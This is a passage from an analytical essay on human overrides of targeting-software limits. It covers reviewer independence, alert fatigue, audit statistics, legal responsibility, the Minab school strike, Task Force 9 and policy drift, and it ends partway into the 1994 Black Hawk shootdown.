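| Nobody | 40 | 95 | −55 |
| Independent | 32 | 9.5 | +22.5 |
| Passes 90% of everything | 36 | 85.5 | −49.5 |
| Independent half the time, defers the other half | 36 | 52.25 | −16.25 |

When the reviewer approves 90% of all overrides, good and bad alike, the proportion of good ones stays at 30%, the same as with no review. The review looks useful because the number of bad overrides falls, but rejecting one override in ten at random would do as well and save five minutes each time.

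Few reviewers are completely independent, so it helps to know how much deference the procedure can stand. Let c be the share of cases in which the reviewer simply goes along with the operator. Then

good overrides left = 40 × (0.8 + 0.2c)

bad overrides left = 95 × (0.1 + 0.9c)

The two are equal when c is about 0.29. If good and bad overrides count equally, a reviewer who defers more than 29% of the time leaves the force worse off than if it had banned overrides. (All these numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a little deference uses up the benefit.)

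Even the fully independent reviewer is not enough if a bad override does five times as much harm as a good one does good. The 9.5 bad overrides that get through would then cancel out the benefit of 47.5 good ones, but only 32 good ones get through. To break even, the reviewer would have to pass fewer than 7% of the bad overrides without rejecting any more of the good ones. A force that weighs mistakes this heavily needs another source of evidence, such as the drone, or should make the limit impossible to override.

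### How rank, shared screens and haste destroy independence

A junior reviewer will find it hard to refuse a colonel who is pressing for a strike. A superior, whom Arkin and colleagues suggest as the second approver for their two-key rule, would not face that pressure but may be the person who wants the target destroyed. A better choice is someone of sufficient rank who is not responsible for the mission and whose career does not depend on the person requesting approval. The reviewer should also write down a judgment before seeing the operator's.

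Two people who look at the same screen can make the same mistake. If the map has the clinic in the wrong place, both will check the wrong building and agree about it. The second person therefore needs different evidence, which in the clinic case means the original informant's report and a new picture of the building, not the operator's summary.

Haste does the most damage because a shared deadline pushes the operator and the reviewer toward the same answer. A reviewer with 30 seconds can confirm that the operator filled in the form, but cannot check whether the operator's reason for the override is true. Reviewers need the authority to let the deadline pass, and their superiors have to accept that some real targets will escape as a result.

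### Warnings that people stop reading

Hospitals have measured how clinicians respond when software warns them too often. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Across the studies, clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Such wide ranges are of little use in judging any one alert, so a single large study is more informative. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. But the share judged appropriate differed greatly between two kinds of alert that clinicians overrode almost equally often.

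| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians rightly dismissed about 71 of every 100 allergy alerts and wrongly dismissed about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A manager who looked only at override rates would have treated the two alerts alike, although the allergy alerts mostly need to be cut back and the kidney alerts mostly need more attention from clinicians. Reviewers judged whether dismissals were appropriate by applying criteria to medical records, so these figures are not counts of patients who came to harm.

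The number of warnings seems to matter as well as their quality. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same visit, and that they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The researchers did not assign the number of reminders at random, so these results may partly reflect that patients who trigger many reminders are harder to treat according to standard guidelines.

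This is a reason not to attach a warning to every imperfect record in targeting software. If most of the photographs in a database are more than 90 days old, a red label about age appears on nearly every target, and operators soon learn to ignore it. The software could instead rank the warnings and require the full procedure only when old data coincide with a more serious concern, such as a school or clinic within a few hundred metres. Somebody should also remove warnings that operators rightly dismiss nearly every time.

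### Moral buffers

A procedure can slow an operator down without making the decision feel more serious. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, raised this worry in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004). She used "moral buffer" to mean a layer between people and the results of their actions that lets them feel less responsible. A screen can act as a moral buffer because the person who clicks sees a symbol disappear rather than a building collapse. Software that recommends the attack adds to the effect if the operator starts to think the computer made the decision.

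Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65% of volunteers went up to the highest voltage. The figure fell to 40% with the victim in the same room, and to 30% when volunteers had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate. The experiments did not involve weapons or computers, and Cummings makes an argument about design but does not test one. The argument is still a plausible account of how a tidy screen could make a bad override easier.

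The easiest remedy is to label the override button with the action it authorises, such as "attack a building listed as a clinic", rather than "resolve conflict", which hides what the operator is about to do. The screen can also show how many people normally use the building at that hour. The aim is not to distress operators, who may judge no better when frightened. The bail judges who overreacted to vivid cases are a reason to be careful with pictures.

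The second approval can become a moral buffer too. The operator may think that the reviewer will catch any mistake, while the reviewer assumes that the operator has looked closely. One way to reduce this is to have each person sign a different statement, so that nobody can rely on someone else's signature. The operator vouches that the report exists and describes this building, the reviewer vouches that they have read and checked the original, and the commander makes the decision to attack.

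### Maven's tempo and the fastest button on the screen

According to figures from journalist Katrina Manson, reported in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models to it and about 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure how many targets the software can process, not how many strikes the military carries out.

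The time available for each targeting decision depends on how many people share the work. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks uses the average of 86 seconds per strike, but that would be right only if one team made all the decisions one after another. A cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts, the size reported in the US exercises, would have 14,400 working minutes a day, or about 14 minutes of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets. At 5,000 targets, that falls to just under three minutes, which is barely enough to read a report and too short for an eight-minute override.

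Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the software had picked them. This is one person's experience, and GZERO Media does not report whether any of those targets were wrong. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to keep control.

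The targeter would not have met any of the seven steps, because he was accepting the machine's recommendation. If agreeing takes two seconds and disagreeing takes eight minutes, people under pressure will agree. So a designer who adds steps to overrides toward force must also consider how easy it is to accept a recommendation. Rejecting a proposed target should take one press and require no reason at the time. Accepting one could require the operator to open the latest image, or to state what the building is before the software shows its own label. Even 30 seconds of this for each of 5,000 targets would take 2,500 minutes a day, about a sixth of the cell's time. A force unwilling to spend that time should process fewer targets.

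The commentary in War on the Rocks proposes using an AI "red team" to do some of the checking by arguing against each target. That could help if the red team has access to other data, but if it reads the same database, it could miss errors in that data, just as two people checking the same screen could.

### What is known about the Minab strike

The strike on a school in Minab is the most important recent case for anyone designing these steps, though most of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous officials. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school on February 28, 2026. By 2016, a fence and a separate entrance had divided it from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. But according to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school building a military target in the target coding it passed to Central Command, which ran the war.

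The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Without that link, no warning screen could have shown the commanders the analyst's note.

They did reportedly have a more general warning. CNN's sources said in July that the system for developing targets flagged records that relied on years-old data and needed another check. sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026), a Greek version of the report, adds that a senior officer then had to approve adding such a site to the strike list. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies the databases as MIDB, an old Pentagon system, and MARS, its intended replacement. Senior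 commanders went ahead anyway, and Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

If this is accurate, the Pentagon already had a soft limit with a warning and senior approval, and it failed for reasons a designer could have predicted. The approving officers faced the same deadline as the people who wanted the targets. Such warnings may also have been too common for the school to stand out. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports CNN's finding that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the intelligence on mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed sites largely unchecked.

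By this account, senior commanders overrode warnings about old intelligence when they approved the strike that hit the school. But the account relies on anonymous sources, and no public record shows which officer approved the site, what that officer saw on the screen, or whether one approval covered a whole list. No source reports that Maven advised against the strike, or that anyone tried to stop it and was refused.

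Maven's part was apparently less direct. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Both accounts may be true, since people who believe the software checks the age of the data will not check it themselves, even if nobody built that check. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Palantir has since added one, which a source says has already found some anomalies.

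Zee News also relays that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. An independent reviewer from one of those teams, with a recent satellite image, would have had a good chance of seeing the playground. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) notes that attackers are legally required to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A senior officer's signature does not verify this unless somebody looks at the building.

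The Pentagon's report could change this account, but in mid-October officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### When there are only seconds

Planners of a strike on a fixed site like the one in Minab have at least minutes, and usually days, to override a recommendation, but air defence crews often don't have even minutes. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears on radar 24 kilometres away, and the crew must fire before it comes within six kilometres. They have 60 seconds. If identifying the object takes 40, the remaining 20 are too few for a second approver to read anything useful.

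War on the Rocks describes automated air defences as completing engagements without a person, but only within narrow conditions that someone set beforehand. Any override therefore has to be built into those conditions. Before the watch begins, the commander decides which directions and speeds count as threatening, which airliner routes the battery must leave alone, and when the crew may overrule the system's identification and fire. A second person checks these settings against the flight schedules and confirms that the schedules are current. The settings expire at the end of the watch.

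The careful steps still happen, but hours before the engagement. During the engagement, the crew needs only a way to stop the system from engaging a particular object, and perhaps a single press to fire if the conditions agreed beforehand are met. The crew also needs to practice both, because in the Patriot shootdowns nobody stopped the automated engagement in time. But the people who choose the settings cannot foresee everything. A diverted airliner may fit the description of a threat, and the crew then has a few seconds to notice.

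### The clinic at both speeds

In the slow version, the operator opens the warning at 14:00. The screen lists the no-strike entry and the old photograph separately, with a date for each. The operator types that an informant saw the staff and patients leave, and attaches the report. An intelligence officer from another team reads the report itself and notices that the informant was watching at 22:00, when any clinic might look empty. She refuses to approve the override without new drone footage of the clinic.

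The drone arrives at 14:30 and its crew watches the building for an hour. If patients come and go, the strike does not go ahead. If the crew sees only men carrying ammunition crates and confirms that this is the building on the map, she can approve the exception for this building until 17:30. The commander still has to judge the expected harm to the neighbours and whether the law requires a warning first. Headquarters gets a message and has time to object. If the aircraft is not ready by 17:30, the limit applies again and somebody has to look at the building again.

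In the fast version, rockets start landing on a patrol, and radar traces them to the clinic's yard. The next salvo may come in 60 seconds. The software advises against firing back because the clinic is on the no-strike list, and there is no time to send a drone or get a second opinion. The actions the operator may take depend on what the commander decided beforehand.

Suppose the commander had a drone check the clinic at noon, found it empty, and approved return fire until 15:00 if rockets came from the yard. The operator can then fire with one press, and anyone watching the video can stop the strike if people appear. Without that approval, the limit holds, and the patrol takes cover or moves while the commander decides whether the exception for troops under fire applies. If an informant reports between two salvos that the clinic is empty, the setting should not change, because nobody has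 time to find out when the informant last looked.

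## Recording overrides, assigning responsibility and finding misuse

Suppose the operator in the clinic case gets the exception, the aircraft strikes at 17:10, and the next morning local people say the building was full of patients. An investigator has to find out whether the informant lied, the drone crew watched the wrong building, or the intelligence officer signed without reading. The drone video may survive, but nobody can recover what was on the operator's screen unless the software saved it.

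### What the record should contain

| Field | Clinic example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not strike | Whether the operator acted against the software at all |
| Limit | No-strike entry, with the command that owns it | Whether the right authority lifted it |
| Evidence shown | The entry, the old photograph and the informant's report, with their dates | What each person could have known |
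| Reason given | "Informant saw staff and patients leave" | Whether the reason was true and answered the warning |
| People | Operator, intelligence officer and commander | Whether the second approver was independent |
| Times | Warning at 14:00, approval at 15:35, strike at 17:10 | Whether anyone had time to read the evidence |
| Outcome | Building destroyed, ammunition not confirmed | Whether the override was right |
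| Software version | Versions of the program, its rules and its map | Whether a known fault affected the advice |

The software should save copies of the evidence, not just links to it. If the record only links to a no-strike entry and somebody deletes that entry after the strike, the investigator may conclude that there was never a warning. The record also needs the exact text of any language model's answer, because the model may answer the same request differently the next day.

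The outcome is the last field that can be filled in, and the hardest. The unit that ordered the strike should not fill it in alone, and "unknown" has to be an acceptable answer, or people will guess.

To estimate how often operators wrongly override recommendations, supervisors need records of the recommendations operators accepted as well as those they overrode. They also need records of requests that a second approver refused, since an operator may ask someone else after a refusal.

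The system should fill in most of the fields automatically, because an operator may be too busy to do so in an emergency. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. He later said that his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping the log during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Only the reason for an override has to come from the operator, who in an emergency can speak it aloud or add it afterwards, as long as the record shows when it was given.

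The names in an override record are reliable only if people use their own log-ins. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, examined access to patient records at four hospital trusts and found that staff at two of them had lent each other their log-ins. In a targeting cell, a borrowed log-in would let one person supply both signatures.

### Sending the record to lawyers at once

Arkin and colleagues designed a robot that immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities when an operator overrides it to use force. They expected operators to be more careful because people who could act on possibly illegal force would learn of it right away. The notification would also make the record harder to lose.

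The need for secrecy is a serious obstacle to sending override messages to international authorities. A message sent within seconds of an override could reveal where the aircraft are or that the force has an informant in the town. Arkin and colleagues do not say which authorities would receive the message or what those authorities would do with it.

A force could instead send an outside body a digest, a short code that a computer calculates from the records. The digest would not reveal the target, and sending only one a day would also hide the number of overrides. If someone later changed a word in a record, recalculating the digest would give a different result and expose the change. This method cannot detect an override that nobody recorded.

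Fear of blame is a bigger problem than secrecy here, because military lawyers have the necessary clearances. Arkin and colleagues designed the message to lawyers for overrides of law-of-war restrictions, partly to frighten the operator. If every override triggers the same message, an officer who stops a doubtful strike draws a lawyer's attention, while an officer who accepts a bad recommendation does not.

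Lawyers could instead receive a message about every strike on a listed building, whether the operator had overridden a warning, used a waiver or followed the software's advice. An operator could not then avoid scrutiny by following the advice.

### Who answers for a wrong override

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp think states should design autonomous weapons so that people can take back control, and should penalise wrongful uses of that ability. They would not hold a person responsible for an intervention that was justified in the circumstances, whatever the result, but they would hold a person responsible for stopping the system from working properly or making it do something unlawful or more harmful.

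These two rules conflict if an intervention was reasonable but made things worse. The sensible reading is that the bad result starts an inquiry, in which investigators ask what the person knew. Jensen and Sharp do not say what justifies an intervention. In the clinic case, an investigator could ask whether a competent officer with the same report, video and time would have believed the building was empty.

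Criminal liability also depends on the person's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians, or a hospital that is not a military objective. It normally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers commonly read this as excluding recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk). But when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, it held that a reckless attack on civilians could be wilful.

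| What the operator believed about the clinic | State of mind | Likely consequence if it was working and protected |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are inside | Knowledge | A war crime |
| Patients may well be inside, but checking is a nuisance | Recklessness | A war crime on the tribunal's reading, doubtful under the Rome Statute |
| It is empty, because the operator never read when the informant was watching | Negligence | Discipline, or a lesser charge under national law |
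| It is empty, after a careful check that turned out to be wrong | Reasonable mistake | Probably none for the operator |

The United States has not joined the Rome Statute and would normally try its own troops under US military law, which also punishes culpably negligent killing and neglect of duty.

Commanders are responsible for what they order and, in some cases, for what their subordinates do. Under the Rome Statute, a commander is liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Override records affect this liability because they can help show what a commander knew. A commander who receives monthly reports that operators are inventing reasons for overrides can hardly claim ignorance, and one who refuses to read the reports may still meet the "should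 have known" standard.

### Who answers when nobody overrides

An officer who approves a strike that the software wrongly recommended has still made the decision, but if the officer had three minutes and no sign of a problem, the mistake may have been reasonable. The officer's commander is then not liable under command responsibility either, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. People can therefore die without anyone being criminally liable, although the state remains responsible under international law for unlawful acts by its forces.

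Arkin and colleagues answer a related objection by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what a fully autonomous robot does. They propose that the operator, the commander, whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code all explicitly accept responsibility beforehand. Developers would also have to accept responsibility for each constraint before anyone could use it in the field.

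This would work well for a decision-support system, where a mistake often begins long before the operator sees it. At Minab, the mistake reportedly began with a target label that nobody had updated. If each label has a named owner and a date for its next check, an investigator can ask why the owner missed the date. But requiring a signature is unfair if the signer has no means of doing the job. A clerk with 40,000 labels to check in a month, for example, is not the main person at fault when one is wrong.

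Jensen and Sharp concentrate on penalties for people who intervene wrongly. It is just as important to penalize people who fail to intervene when they should, because otherwise the safest way for operators to protect their careers is to do whatever the software recommends.

### Whether a logged warning counts against the operator

A logged warning can become evidence against an operator because it helps show what they knew. After the Kunduz hospital attack in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. Its investigators found that those involved did not know they were attacking a hospital, and General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The aircrew had taken off without the no-strike list. If the hospital's entry had appeared on a screen and someone had dismissed it, that person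 would have had a much weaker defence of ignorance.

But a dismissed warning proves only that the operator had a reason to check. The log becomes a good defence if it also shows that the operator opened the report, asked for a drone and waited an hour for it. An operator who expects a fair investigation therefore has a reason to want a detailed record.

Jensen and Sharp, in the Lieber Institute article, expect people to hesitate to override because they will doubt their own judgment, and to hesitate more as the machines get more accurate. Blame would add to this. Suppose an operator thinks that a recommended strike is wrong with probability p. Let B be the blame for stopping a good strike and C the blame for accepting a bad one. An operator who only wants to minimise expected blame will stop the strike when

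p × C > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + C).

If an operator would be blamed equally for wrongly stopping a strike and for wrongly letting it proceed, the operator stops it when it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly stopping it carries four times as much blame, the operator has to be more than 80% sure that the strike is wrong. That threshold is far too high for a strike that may kill civilians. Blame should be roughly proportional to harm, so operators should expect more blame for a careless override that leads to force than for one that leads to restraint.

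Before elections, the bail judges were more likely to follow advice to detain, and they may have been responding to blame in this way. That result is not about logging, so we can only guess how much a logged warning would change a military operator's choices.

Civil aviation offers one way to reduce the fear of punishment. Pilots in the United States who report their own violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. Every override is deliberate, so a force could not copy this rule unchanged, but it could promise not to punish an honest and reasonable override, and withdraw that promise from anyone who lied about the reason.

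Logging warnings also gives suppliers an incentive to attach one to every target, so that after any disaster they can claim they warned the operator. The record should therefore show how many other warnings the operator saw that day, because dismissing one warning out of 300 is weak evidence of the operator's state of mind.

### Allowing exceptions first and auditing them later

Computer security has long used a looser kind of override, in which people give themselves access and somebody checks afterwards. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, called this approach optimistic because it is based on the assumption that most requests are legitimate. His example is an employee who arrives early to print a proposal before a deadline, finds that someone has changed the printer settings, and cannot reach the administrator.

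Povey divided actions into legitimate ones, dangerous ones and questionable ones, which may be reasonable but need privileges the user does not normally have. His system allows a questionable action only if another action can undo it, and it records both in a log that users can add to but not alter. For example, if an administrator later decides that an employee should not have changed the printer settings, the administrator restores the old ones. Povey built a prototype that could reverse changes to files.

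Povey states that the approach assumes users are generally trustworthy, they seldom need exceptions, and an administrator can repair the damage. The last assumption does not hold for a strike, which cannot be undone. Povey thought the approach suited health care better than accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience.

Some actions around a strike are reversible. An operator could open a restricted intelligence report, redirect a drone or put a strike on hold, and explain later. A change to a no-strike entry is also reversible, but only until someone attacks the building. Software could accept an urgent correction immediately but block any strike that relies on it until a second person has checked it.

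*Discretionary Overriding of Access Control in the Privilege Calculus* (Rissanen and Sadighi Firozabadi, 2004) lets a user override a refusal but requires the appropriate managers to audit and approve the override. Its algorithm uses the access policy to identify who has the authority to approve. A targeting cell could use the same idea to find an approver when the usual one is off duty, which would also stop operators from choosing a friend to approve their overrides.

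#### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals adopted this kind of access widely, because locking a doctor out of a record may harm the patient. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital record system that relied on it heavily. They found that staff used the exceptions too often, and in too much of the hospital, for the access to be exceptional. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were ready-made or uninformative.

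Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that access by exception in that study involved about half of 100,000 patient records and about 45% of users. The share of all accesses that staff made by exception could be much lower, since a single exception is enough for a record to be counted.

Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff to document why they granted themselves access and the organisation to follow up each incident as a nonconformity. Yet Riksrevisjonen found no systematic follow-up of staff access at the trusts it examined. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* may explain why. In the simulation, auditing every exception at a large hospital was not feasible, and checking even a few percent was a very large job.

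A military force would have far fewer overrides to read. A cell that handled 1,000 recommendations a day and overrode 4% of them would produce 40 overrides. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 13 hours, or a working day for two people. At 5,000 recommendations a day, the review would take about 67 hours, and the reviewers would probably start to skim.

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), by Fabbri and LeFevre, proposes software that looks for an ordinary explanation of each access to a medical record, such as the patient's appointment with the doctor who opened it, so that auditors need to read only the unexplained accesses. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), this method could explain more than 94% of accesses. But the University of Michigan's health system logged over four million accesses in one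 week. If the method explained 94% of those, auditors would still have more than 240,000 to read.

In targeting, the software could match each override to a drone flight, an informant's report and a mission order. An override with none of these deserves a quick review, but even one with all three may be wrong, because a dishonest operator who knows what the software checks can arrange for matching records.

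People still need to read the cases, even with machine learning. Yeng and colleagues tested several methods on simulated hospital logs. When the task was to detect unusual behaviour, about a third of the flags raised by even the most precise method were wrong. The methods were much better at separating malicious from harmless access, but the researchers warn that real logs are noisier than simulated ones. Real logs also rarely show who was guilty, so it is hard to know how well any method works.

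### How people misuse an override

The simplest form of misuse is recording a false reason for an override. An operator who wants to hit a clinic before a shift ends might write that a drone had confirmed it was empty when no drone had flown. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the reason with the flight log. Identical wording across many overrides is also a warning sign, though it may only mean that operators are busy.

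Colleagues can also trade approvals. Suppose an officer approves 60% of all requests but 95% of those from one friend, who does the same in return. Each approval looks proper by itself, and the pattern appears only when pairs of people are compared. The pattern may be innocent, since two careful officers might send each other good requests. Trading is easier to prevent than to detect if the software assigns each reviewer at random from those on duty. Supervisors could also occasionally submit an invented request with an obvious fault and check whether the reviewer refuses it.

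Relabelling a clinic as a warehouse is the hardest misuse to find, because it leaves no override to examine. Catching it requires the software to log every label change and reviewers to check changes made shortly before a strike. The person who wants the strike should not be able to change the label alone.

People can also relabel the situation instead of the building. Rules often allow a faster procedure when troops are in danger, so the quickest way past a review may be to declare an emergency. People may do this honestly, because they have come to use "danger" more broadly than the people who wrote the rule did.

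### Task Force 9 in Syria

Task Force 9 was a secretive US special operations unit that directed American ground operations in Syria and worked with local forces against the Islamic State. In November 2021 The New York Times reported that the unit had avoided much of the normal review of air strikes by classing them as self-defence.

A planned strike normally went through several checks. Drones watched the target, sometimes for days, analysts looked for civilians, and military lawyers advised on the law. Commanders outside the unit could refuse permission and sometimes did. Troops in immediate danger could skip most of this and call in aircraft directly.

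The task force mostly advised its partners from behind the front line. Even so, an Air Force officer who had reviewed its strikes told the newspaper that by late 2018 it was claiming self-defence for about 80% of them. A former officer who had deployed with the unit said the rules covered anyone who showed "hostile intent" as well as direct attacks. He or she said the unit interpreted hostile intent broadly, so that in some cases it could include a car miles away from friendly troops.

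The report centred on a strike on March 18, 2019, near Baghuz, the last town the Islamic State held in Syria. The task force called in an American jet, which bombed a crowd beside a river. Air Force staff in Qatar, watching sharper drone video than the task force had, saw women and children in the crowd and were shocked. An Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, asked for the evidence to be kept and reported a possible war crime. He later alleged to Senate staff that officials had deliberately got around the strike process and that a unit had made false entries in its strike log.

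Central Command told the newspaper that the strike was legitimate self-defence and that the people who called it in had taken appropriate steps to rule out the presence of civilians. It said that about 80 people had died, including 16 fighters and four civilians. It could not determine the status of the other 60, partly because women and children sometimes took up arms for the group.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a review by General Michael Garrett. In findings published in May 2022, Garrett concluded that the ground commander had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement and that nobody had tried to hide the casualties. He put the death toll at 52 fighters and four civilians. He also found that failures to follow policy on reporting and investigating the strike had caused delays, but the Pentagon punished nobody.

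Garrett's findings contradict the more serious allegations about Baghuz, although he was an Army general reviewing his own institution. They do not settle whether the unit misused self-defence as a justification more generally. The 80% figure comes from one unnamed officer, and a unit whose partners were in heavy fighting would have had many real emergencies. Still, when four out of five strikes go through an emergency procedure, someone outside the unit should review a sample of them.

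Decision-support software could have the same weakness. If it drops the no-strike warning whenever an operator selects "troops under fire", a supervisor who counts overrides will find few or none. The supervisor also has to count how often operators select the emergency option, and compare those selections with other signs of an emergency, such as radio calls from the patrol or radar tracks of incoming rockets.

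### What a high override rate can reveal

Suppose operators across a force override 4% of recommendations. One unit receives 200 recommendations in a month, so its supervisor expects eight overrides but finds 18. If each recommendation has the same 4% chance of an override, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k overrides is

P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(200 − k),

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k recommendations out of 200. Adding up the chances for 18 and above gives about 0.12%, or one in 800. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for this unit, if the supervisor had a reason to look at it in particular.

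Chance is a better explanation if the supervisor picked the unit out of many. Among 100 units that all behave normally, the probability that at least one reaches 18 overrides is about 12% in a given month and about 77% over a year of monthly checks. A supervisor who investigates at 14 overrides, which seems suspicious for a single unit, will get about three false alarms a month.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses real problems. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 units below 5% in a month, the threshold has to be 19, so the unit with 18 would not trigger it. But a unit whose true rate had doubled to 8% would reach 19 in only about one month in four. A low threshold with a mild first response, such as reading the overrides, makes more sense than a high threshold that leads straight to a disciplinary inquiry.

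The calculation also assumes that every unit gets similar cases. Suppose operators override 13% of recommendations near listed buildings and 3% of the rest, and that one recommendation in ten is near a listed building. This gives the overall rate of 4%. If the unit works in a town where half the recommendations are near listed buildings, its expected number of overrides is 16. It would then reach 18 about a third of the time without doing anything unusual.

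Overrides are often not independent either. If 11 of the 18 concern the same abandoned clinic, the unit has made one judgment 11 times, and the other seven are close to the number the supervisor would expect. The supervisor should then have someone check the clinic's entry before blaming the operators.

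## Keeping exceptions from becoming the rule

Honest overrides can change a policy too. Each of the 11 overrides at the abandoned clinic may have been right, but by the eleventh the operators had probably learned to click past clinic warnings in general. This is policy drift, a gradual change in what a policy means in practice that nobody decided to make.

### How limits drift

Drift can start with precedent. An officer approves a strike on a listed clinic because two informants report that the building is empty and drone footage supports them. The next request relies on two informants without drone footage, and the operator points to the earlier approval. The one after that relies on a single informant. Each request looks much like the last, so the reviewer compares it with the previous approval instead of the rule.

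Local habits can form without anyone approving them. Suppose the drone video loads slowly at night, so the night shift accepts a phone call from the drone crew instead. New staff learn the job from the people next to them and may never find out that the procedure requires the video.

Headquarters can also reset a limit to match what people already do. Suppose a command requires special approval for any strike expected to kill more than 10 civilians, and the strikes it approves typically run 20% above the limit. A periodic review notices the mismatch and adopts the practice as the new limit. If this happens at every review, the limit after n reviews is

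limit = 10 × 1.2^n.

| Reviews | Limit | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 12 | 20% |
| 2 | 14.4 | 44% |
| 3 | 17.3 | 73% |
| 4 | 20.7 | 107% |
| 5 | 24.9 | 149% |

The limit reaches about 25 even though no review raised it by more than a fifth. A reviewer who sees only the current limit and the latest approvals finds the same small gap between them each time.

The calculation assumes that approvals rise with the limit. If commanders only needed strikes at 12, the limit would rise only once. The first review after a change helps show whether the assumption holds. If strikes above the limit have almost disappeared, the old limit may have been too low. If strikes are now 20% above the new limit, people are probably treating the limit as a starting point for negotiation.

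Limits can also drift toward restraint. If commanders habitually stay 20% below the limit and each review lowers the limit to match, a limit of 10 falls to about 3.3 after five reviews. Troops who need support may then have to wait for special approval of strikes that the original policy left to the commander on the spot.

### Software that learns from overrides

A developer may try to improve a decision-support system by retraining it on operators' decisions, treating each override as the correct answer. In the earlier example, operators overrode 135 of 1,000 refusals, and 95 of those overrides were wrong. About 70% of the overrides used for retraining would therefore be errors labeled as correct.

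Suppose the same 1,000 kinds of case come back after each retraining. The software has learned every override perfectly, and operators accept the recommendations it changed as a result. Operators still override 80% of the remaining wrong refusals and 10% of the remaining right ones.

| Round | Right refusals at the start | Wrong refusals at the start | Overrides during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
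| 1 | 950 | 50 | 135 |
| 2 | 855 | 10 | 94 |
| 3 | 770 | 2 | 79 |
| 4 | 693 | 0 | 70 |
| 5 | 623 | 0 | 62 |

After the fifth retraining, the software has corrected nearly all of its 50 mistakes, but it has also dropped 389 correct refusals, leaving only 561. Overrides have fallen by more than half, which a supervisor could easily take as a sign that the software has improved.

Real software would learn from overrides less predictably. It might ignore a few odd cases, or it might generalise from 11 overrides at one clinic to every clinic in the region. The refusals that operators obeyed are also unreliable training data, because the record looks like agreement even when the operator was wrong to obey.

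### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurds in northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) recounts that the fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. One controller on an AWACS radar plane had let the helicopters into the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters did not know this. The National Interest's *Tragedy* adds that the day's tasking order, which lists planned flights, contained no details about the helicopters.

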